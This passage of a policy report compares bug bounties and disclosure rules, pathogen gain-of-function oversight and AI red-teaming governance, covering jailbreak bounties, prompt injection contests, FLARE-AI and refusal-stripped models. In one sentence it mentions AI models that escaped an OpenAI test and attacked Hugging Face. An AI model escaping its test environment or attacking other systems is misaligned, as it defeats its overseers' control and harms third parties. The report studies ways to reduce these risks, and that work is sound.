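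The third failure produced many reports but hardly any danger. Oyama and colleagues recount that the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had written in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports had identified real vulnerabilities. Writing a plausible report now took almost no effort, while checking one still took an expert's time. Stenberg had been reluctant to cut the reward because doing so would also put off some highly skilled researchers.

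Large companies have had the same problem. The bounty platform Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving too many AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Worthless reports can delay the repair of a real flaw, although they don't create new exploits.

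### Leaks from the secret trade

Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 its former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, Williams took at least eight exploit components over about three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, and the department put the company's loss at $35 million.

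Trenchant had strict security and vetted employees, but Williams was one of the people it trusted most. The exploits were worth stealing because they were secret. If Trenchant had reported the flaws to the vendors, most of what Williams took would have become worthless as users installed the patches. A private collection of jailbreaks that still work is worth stealing for the same reason, whoever owns it.

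Governments have lost control of exploits, with damaging results. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency, and criminals and foreign governments used one of them in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) cites both attacks as examples of what can happen when a government relies on unpatched flaws. Even a perfect fix takes time to protect people. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before WannaCry, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

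### Rules that limit the damage

Most bounty programmes begin with a scope, which lists the systems people may test and the methods they may use. People who stay within it can usually expect payment and protection from legal action. Scope rules would have prevented the Minnesota experiment, because the maintainers had never agreed to it.

Programmes also ask researchers to prove that a flaw exists without doing damage. A researcher who finds a way into a customer database should show that access is possible and then stop. This can conflict with rules against worthless reports, which often require a working demonstration. Oyama and colleagues describe how GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported private keys that it had found exposed in public. Reviewers refused to pay without proof that somebody could exploit the keys, and GitGuardian would have had to start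 attacking the systems to provide it.

Platforms have also adopted rules to deter bad reports. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn a payment, and Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam. Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model of such rules, in which researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. In the model, the rules discourage some researchers but don't affect attackers, because attackers don't submit reports.

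In the model's main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If checking reports costs the company nothing, the rules raise its total costs by 9% because attackers win the race more often. At a moderate cost of checking, the rules make almost no difference, and above that the company gains from them. The model ties the number of reports to the effort of skilled researchers, but projects like curl received too many reports from people with little skill. A rule that kept out only those people would do better than the model predicts.

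Disclosure deadlines discourage companies from ignoring good reports. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details so that users can install the fix. The threat of publication is useful because a vendor would otherwise lose little by waiting, but if the deadline passes without a fix, publication leaves users more exposed than before.

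Companies can also pay more for reports that are easy to act on. Google adjusts its rewards for report quality, and Wang and colleagues say its engineers often find exceptionally good reports easier to turn into fixes. The number of these reports tripled after July 2024. This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a bounty, since it suggests that people will work harder to help the defender if they are paid to.

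The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose or keep secret the software flaws its agencies find or buy. Under its 2017 charter, a board with members from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments considers each flaw. The board weighs how useful the flaw is for spying or police work against how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely adversaries are to find the flaw. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

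So the rediscovery rate is an official part of the decision, even though nobody knows it with much confidence. The process also has a large gap, because agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers can restrict what the government may disclose. A broker who sells an exploit on condition of secrecy can keep the flaw from being fixed even if officials would prefer to report it.

### Partial fixes

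These rules work best when someone can stop an exploit by changing a few lines of code. Companies can rarely fix a language model that way. Training may make an attack succeed less often, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but a small success rate is enough for an attacker who can try many times.

OpenAI has dealt with this partly by limiting what it will buy. Its safety bounty, which is separate from its biology bounty, covers several listed kinds of flaw. OpenAI considers others case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only make a model rude or produce information that anyone can easily find with a search engine. These limits give participants little reason to produce attacks that the company can't do anything about. However, the most serious jailbreaks may also be the hardest to fix, and OpenAI and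 Anthropic still pay for them through private programmes.

Disclosure deadlines designed for software flaws don't work well for AI jailbreaks. Publishing a software flaw after 90 days is reasonable if most users have a fix by then. If a jailbreak still works after 90 days, publishing it gives attackers a working method, possibly for every model built in a similar way. But without a deadline, a developer could leave a dangerous weakness unfixed for years without anybody knowing. One compromise would be to keep the attack itself private but publish, on a fixed date, that the weakness exists, how serious it is and how far the developer has reduced it. That would create some of the idea and attention hazards that Bostrom described, though it would probably be less dangerous than releasing the prompt.

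The software around a model is different because companies can patch it in the ordinary way. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards for flaws in this software. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000. OpenAI had already raised that $100,000 limit from $20,000 before these changes, so the new maximum of $172,000 comes from bonuses.

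Those bonuses reward several things. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, and says a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate a bug and write a fix. Loyal participants earn more as they move up five tiers, and short campaigns offer extra money for testing new features. OpenAI will also apply the new rates to reports it hasn't paid for, and make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. This is fair to people who had just reported something, and if companies do it regularly, researchers will have less reason to delay reporting a flaw in the hope of a higher reward.

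If OpenAI's participants respond as Google's did, the company should expect reports to increase moderately and good reports to increase more. But Wang and colleagues studied people working in 2024, before AI tools became common in bug hunting. OpenAI is now also using its own models to look for weaknesses. In November it announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would join its staff for the next round of this work, which it calls a "security sprint". The more flaws OpenAI can find this way, the more of its bounty money should go towards flaws its own searches miss.

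### One attack, many companies

A software bounty usually sends a report to the one company that can fix the flaw. Telling one company isn't enough if the same attack works on several companies' models, as the strongest attacks in Gray Swan's contests did. Even a flaw in a single model can reappear in dozens of products built on the same technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

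Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues have been working since about 2024 on how outsiders report flaws in AI systems. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) summarises the group's earlier proposals. The group first argued for legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith, and for a disclosure process that covers safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities. They then tried out their ideas with hundreds of red-teamers at the DEF CON hacking conference. In 2025 they combined the results into proposals for how outsiders should report flaws and what infrastructure they would need.

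*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three let people report anonymously. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest 53, and many asked for a model's name but not the exact version or how the person had accessed it. The paper found little evidence that AI developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors, even when other models might have the same flaw. Researchers said that filling in several overlapping forms was a burden, and some posted jailbreaks on social media instead.

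Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source website where a person fills in one form and chooses who should receive it. Only six fields are required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the site doesn't accept because possessing it may be a crime. The site then suggests which developers, government agencies and databases to notify, and produces a report that their computers can process automatically, without keeping a copy. When the site opened in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it.

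Faster sharing would fix one of the clearest problems with private bounties, but it would also give more people the chance to leak an attack. If a report goes to 12 organisations and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%. That risk may be worth accepting if all 12 can protect their users, but not if most have no fix. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason the site doesn't store reports. It would also make sense to send the full attack only to developers whose models it works on, and a general warning to everyone else.

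Software maintainers already have to decide who gets the first warning. In October 2026 OpenAI published a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds, drawing on its experience with the programming language PHP. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the plan leaves this decision to maintainers. A jailbreak that works on many models has no equivalent maintainer. The company that paid for it has the strongest claim to decide, but it competes with the companies that need the warning.

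FLARE-AI doesn't pay for reports, and non-disclosure agreements like the one in OpenAI's biology bounty may forbid people to use it. Developers could solve this by agreeing in advance to share serious findings and split the cost of the reward among the companies whose models were vulnerable. That would also stop one participant from collecting a separate bounty from each company for the same jailbreak, as Birsan's imitators hoped to do.

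Rediscovery rates from software don't measure how often two people independently find the same jailbreak. Contest organisers could measure this by giving the same model to two groups that can't communicate and checking how many of the first group's techniques the second also finds. They would need to compare the underlying techniques, since two people will rarely write exactly the same prompt. If the overlap were high, attackers would probably find most of the techniques too, and paying to find them first would make sense. If it were low, developers would have a strong reason to spend less on finding novel attacks and more on defences that work against attacks nobody has seen.

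## How oversight of gain-of-function research handles the same problem

Software companies mostly decide what to do about a flaw after somebody has found it. In pathogen research that may be too late, because the experiment may already have created a more dangerous microbe. American officials have spent about 15 years trying to judge such experiments in advance. They have rewritten the rules several times, partly because it's hard to define a dangerous experiment before anyone knows its result.

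### The bird flu experiments of 2011

In 2011 a dispute broke out over two studies in which scientists changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch respiratory diseases in much the same way as people do. H5N1 seldom infected humans, but its estimated death rate among people who caught it was about 60%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

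The scientists had already done the work, so the argument was about whether to publish it. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended leaving out the details needed to repeat the experiments. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, and both papers appeared that year.

Blocking publication is a poor way to control a dangerous experiment, because by then the virus exists and the people in the laboratory know how to make it. News that the experiments had worked was also public, and editors could not remove that risk, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard. Editors have rarely tried to block such work. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, cite a 2012 survey of 127 life sciences journals, none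 of which reported refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds.

### From lists of microbes to expected results

Later rules moved the decision to an earlier stage. "Dual-use" research in this table means work whose results could help people or harm them.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides, and when | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | Certain experiments on listed agents | Institutions and funding agencies, before and during the work | Agents not on the list |
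| Funding pause, 2014 | Work reasonably expected to make flu, MERS or SARS viruses more dangerous in mammals | Funding agencies, before or during the work | Other pathogens, private funding |
| Review framework, 2017 | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | The health department, before funding | Other departments, private funding |
| Combined policy, 2024 (never took effect) | A list for one category, the expected result for the other | Institutions and funding agencies, sometimes with their parent department | Private funding |
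| Executive order, 2025 | Work that could make a disease agent more dangerous, with serious effects on society | Funding agencies, immediately | Private funding, until officials write a strategy for it |
| Replacement policy, 2026 | A dangerous result that scientists seek or experts consider reasonably likely, with any biological agent | Researchers, institutions, a review body and funding agencies, before funding and throughout the work | Most private funding, purely computational work |

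A list is easy to apply because scientists know which microbes they have, but it misses any microbe that officials haven't thought to add. In October 2014, after the bird flu dispute and a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House science office switched to a different test. It paused funding for work that people could "reasonably" expect to make certain viruses more harmful or easier to spread, whatever the scientists intended.

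The new test was more open to interpretation. One NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, then sent some of them clarifications. The Congressional Research Service couldn't determine with certainty which of the 36 original projects had stopped.

The best-known dispute concerns an NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in which researchers added parts of other coronaviruses to one from a bat. The modified virus could infect human cells, and critics thought the pause should have covered the project. Others replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers hadn't enhanced it. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied. The two sides agreed about what the modified virus could do but disagreed about what to compare it with. Anyone who applies an expected-result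 test to AI will have the same problem.

The 2017 framework replaced the pause with a review before funding, but only the Department of Health and Human Services set one up. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that the department had reasonable procedures for assessing risk but didn't always share key information about its reviews with the public. In 2023 GAO had asked the department to standardise its terms and explain how it applied its criteria, but by December 2025 it had done neither.

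The 2024 policy combined a list with an expected-result test. Universities had prepared for it, but the White House blocked it by executive order on 5 May 2025, one day before it was due to take effect. The order gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and the office took more than 14 months. In the meantime, NIH suspended existing projects that might fall under the order. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects remained suspended in September 2026. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

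### The 2026 policy

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, and making vaccines or treatments less effective. The harm can include an information hazard, so officials may count the danger of publishing a method as well as the danger of an escape. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of such work.

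If experts expect research to produce one of these outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", it goes to a new independent body, which makes a recommendation to the funding agency. Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. The policy gives no number for this likelihood, which leads to a review, or for the "substantial risk" that leads to a ban. Even after a favourable review, scientists aren't allowed to produce the dangerous outcome and must design the experiment to prevent it.

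Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy, and the review body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If the work unexpectedly meets the policy's definition, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The penalty gives scientists a strong reason to report unexpected results, but it could also punish an honest failure to notice one, which is a good reason to avoid the field.

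According to 虎嗅网, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy is so vague that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) describes similar worries among other supporters of regulation. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful research.

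Privately funded research remains the largest gap in oversight. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Under the new policy, an institution that receives federal life sciences money must report its privately funded work of this kind every year. An institution that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, though refusing may hurt its chances of getting federal money later. A separate law requires anyone who handles listed agents to register, whoever funds the work, but this again leaves out agents that are not on the list. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function work.

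It isn't clear how much of the policy is in operation yet. The review body was due by 18 October 2026. In one place the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and in another 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that the agency was working on implementation, but apparently no agency had announced its guidance or the review body by early December. The suspensions from 2025 continue until both exist.

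### What the research has achieved

Supporters of gain-of-function research say it shows which natural mutations to worry about. If health officials know which changes would help bird flu spread between people, they can look for those changes in samples from farms and prepare vaccines sooner. The potential benefit is real, because H5N1 has since spread to American dairy cattle, and GAO reports 41 confirmed human cases linked to dairy herds between 2024 and December 2025.

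Sceptics reply that a mutation made in a laboratory may never appear in nature, and that companies develop vaccines against the strains that do appear. One article that GAO reviewed found no evidence that earlier coronavirus experiments had helped predict epidemic strains or choose vaccine strains for COVID-19. Another noted that the bird flu and bat coronavirus studies had not led directly to an approved medical product. Supporters consider this standard unfair because basic research usually contributes to a treatment indirectly and years later.

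GAO also interviewed eight experts. Seven thought the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO chose the eight partly to get a range of opinions, so their answers aren't a survey of the field. Most of the 11 journal sources it reviewed were commentaries. The evidence for the benefits therefore consists largely of opinions about a few famous experiments.

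The evidence about accidents is also weak. None of GAO's sources identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research, though one expert thought it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". Another thought a laboratory accident was possible but a natural origin was also plausible. The United States has no single database of laboratory accidents, and institutions don't have to report all of them to the government, so a short list of known accidents is only mildly reassuring.

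Even if regulators agree about the risks, gain- and loss-of-function research are hard to regulate separately, according to *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Loss-of-function research weakens or removes a trait, for example to find out what a gene does. Scientists may do both kinds of research in one project, and a change that weakens a microbe in one respect can strengthen it in another. A rule for only one kind would therefore restrict some of the other, or leave scientists and officials arguing about which kind a project is.

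Some researchers and ethicists would allow the riskiest experiments only if no safer method could bring the same benefit to public health. The Congressional Research Service lists their suggested alternatives, including vaccines that work against many strains, faster vaccine manufacturing and computer modelling. Whether these can replace an experiment depends on its purpose. Faster vaccine manufacturing might save as many lives as knowing which mutations help bird flu spread, but it won't identify the mutations. Supporters and opponents can therefore make almost any experiment look necessary or unnecessary by changing how narrowly they describe its purpose.

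### Charging for the risk

In the US government's assessment of gain-of-function research after the 2014 pause, consultants could put numbers on the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words. To get around this, Farquhar and colleagues proposed that experts estimate only the risk, turn it into a price and add that to the cost of the project. Scientists on the funding panel would then decide, as they already do, whether the research was worth the money.

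Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an outbreak that would do $1 trillion of damage. These figures are invented. The expected damage is $10 million, so the panel should treat the project as costing $11 million. A safer version with a 1 in 10 million chance would have expected damage of $100,000, for a total cost of $1.1 million. The riskier version would have to be ten times as valuable to justify its total cost.

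The price is only as accurate as the estimate of risk. If the true probability could be ten times higher or lower than estimated, the charge for the riskier project could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. Farquhar and colleagues still prefer an explicit, uncertain number to one that a panel uses without realising it, because people can openly debate an explicit number.

Lawmakers could set the price by making laboratories liable for accidents and requiring them to buy insurance. Insurers would have a reason to estimate the risk carefully, because they lose money if they underestimate it. But after foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England in 2007, prosecutors couldn't recover damages because they couldn't show that a specific party had been negligent. A university also couldn't pay for a pandemic by itself, and insurers couldn't pay for the worst ones,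 so lawmakers would probably have to cap the liability. With a cap of $10 billion, the expected payout in the example falls to $100,000 for the riskier project and $1,000 for the safer one, which removes nearly all the financial reason to choose the safer one.

Alternatively, a government body could assess the risk and collect the charge. This could also cover deliberate misuse, where it may be impossible to hold anyone liable afterwards. It would therefore suit AI testing better, where the main fear about a leaked jailbreak is that a stranger will use it. Under either method, the charge shouldn't rise when a laboratory reports an accident, or laboratories will stop reporting them. Both methods also add paperwork, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest pricing whole categories of similar work to reduce the number of assessments.

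### Testing DNA screening with AI

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of something dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., Science, 2025) combined the customs of pathogen research with an AI test of this software. The researchers used AI to redesign harmful proteins and found that the software missed many of the redesigned versions. They did this only on computers, so the result shows a weakness in the screening but not how many of the redesigned proteins would have worked.

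Before publishing, the team shared its findings confidentially with people who could improve the screening software. Updates raised the detection rate, though some of the redesigned proteins still got through. Other scientists needed the data to check the results, but it could also help an attacker learn what the software missed. So the team placed it with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation that manages tiered access. IBBIS considers who is asking and why, and the most sensitive material has the strictest conditions.

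The study meets most of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions for a demonstration that helps defenders. Other people could have tried the same experiment with similar software, relatively few organisations needed the warning first, and those organisations could act on it. The US government has since made it easier for such improvements to reach suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, under a policy issued on 5 November 2026, a federal agency will set screening standards and check that screeners meet them, instead of mostly trusting suppliers' assurances. Laboratories with federal life sciences funding will eventually have to buy from approved suppliers. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers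 of AI design tools.

AI companies could borrow the idea of an independent custodian. If a jailbreak worked on several companies' models, a custodian with no product to sell could give the full attack to the developers of the vulnerable models, selected examples to approved researchers, and a general description to everyone else. Gray Swan already limits access in a similar way, but it also sells security services. The custodian would need good security and a rule for deleting attacks that are no longer useful.

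### Which AI tests would an expected-result rule catch?

The 2026 pathogen policy would cover very few demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities. It exempts purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern, and it applies only once somebody plans to create or modify a biological agent. Wittmann's study and the toxic-molecule demonstration would both have been exempt.

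Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would need a review if it sought to produce a model, dataset or technique that could contribute to severe harm, or if experts thought its work was reasonably likely to produce one. The clearest cases would be projects whose goal is the dangerous product, such as GPT-Red, the retrained gpt-oss and OpenAI's bounty for universal jailbreaks. The rule wouldn't normally cover a test that only asks an existing model questions, or a harmless laboratory trial like Active Site's.

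Prompt injection contests are harder to classify. Organisers expect new attacks, but most would cause limited damage on their own. If the rule had no threshold for damage, reviewers would have to examine every contest. If the threshold were too high, they would miss an attack that does little harm to any one user but works on most leading models.

Regulators would also have to choose a baseline for judging whether a modified model is more dangerous, the same issue that caused the argument over Wuhan. The retrained version of gpt-oss is clearly more dangerous than the one OpenAI released, but it may be no more dangerous than what a competent attacker could make from the published weights. What an attacker could make is the more sensible baseline when a model's weights are public, while the released version makes more sense when only the developer can retrain the model.

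A rule that covers only added abilities would also miss the removal of refusals. Removing refusals takes something away from the model, much as loss-of-function research does with a pathogen, but makes the model more useful to a criminal. A workable rule would have to cover what the finished model can do for an attacker, whether the developer added an ability or removed a protection.

The rule would be weakest against surprises. Experts hadn't expected the insecure-code experiment to make models broadly malicious, so a rule based on expected results would have let it proceed without review. Before July 2026, reviewers might also have considered it possible but highly unlikely that models would escape from an OpenAI test and attack Hugging Face, though they would find that much harder to say now. The pathogen policy's duty to stop and report an unexpected result would help in both cases, if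 somebody is watching closely enough to notice.

### Could a safer test answer the same question?

Sometimes a less dangerous method could clearly answer the same question. The 2023 hackathon didn't need a pandemic virus, and METR's scoring method avoids building a stronger model just to measure it. To test whether a monitor can detect sabotage, researchers can often train a model to do something conspicuous but harmless instead.

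Other questions can't be answered without work closer to the real danger. A developer can't learn what somebody could do by retraining a model from testing its refusals, and a weaker, fixed version of GPT-Red would probably have protected GPT-5.6 less well. The gpt-oss and GPT-Red projects would therefore probably pass a safer-alternative test, though reviewers could still object to how OpenAI stored the results or to the live trial on its vending machine.

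Reviewers could also ask for the work in stages. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI could have first removed the model's refusals and added the browser, then compared the model with its danger threshold. If the model had already crossed the threshold, OpenAI would have known without training it on specialist biology material. If the model had scored far below the threshold, more training would have been easier to justify, because false reassurance would have been harmful. Before each stage, a developer should decide which results would change its plans, and skip the stage if none would.

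This is stricter than asking whether a test would produce useful knowledge, which nearly every test does. It also prevents some arguments over purpose, because it is harder to claim that a test helps answer "should we release this model?" than "how dangerous could AI become?"

### What changes when copying is free

Refusing permission for a pathogen experiment usually keeps the enhanced pathogen from existing, at least until nature or another laboratory makes it. But a capable AI model may stay on sale to millions of people even if permission to test it is refused, and its developer would then know less about it. A review that delays testing but not release could therefore increase the danger, and could also give developers another reason to choose weak tests.

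An escaped virus can spread without anyone's help, unlike a stolen dataset or jailbreak. But a thief can copy a dataset or jailbreak perfectly in seconds, and the owner may never notice because the original is still there. Inspectors can count the sites that hold a listed pathogen, and 226 organisations in the United States were registered to hold one in 2023. Nobody can count the copies of a file in the same way, and deleting the original protects the public only if no copy exists elsewhere.

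Information from pathogen research can also be copied freely, but making a pathogen still requires materials, equipment and skill. DNA screening checks orders at the point where a design becomes a physical object, so someone who used a jailbreak to get help with biology would still face that check. An attacker can use a copied network exploit directly, with no equivalent stage. Free copying therefore matters most for cyberattacks, and a reviewer should require stricter control of the products of cyberattack tests, even when each attack would do less harm than a disease.

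Funding rules would also cover a much smaller share of AI testing than of pathogen research. Private companies do a minority of American research on human pathogens but most of the testing of leading AI models, so a condition on government grants would miss nearly all of that testing. The EU has avoided this gap by placing duties on companies that sell models in its market, regardless of who pays for the tests.

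AI testing also moves faster than gain-of-function research. The American review body is supposed to give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, while Gray Swan's first prompt injection round lasted three weeks. An AI company can run thousands of training experiments in the time a biology laboratory takes to finish one experiment. Reviewers could approve common types of AI test in advance, as Farquhar and colleagues suggested for pricing, and save individual reviews for projects that would create a new attacking model or a large collection of working attacks.
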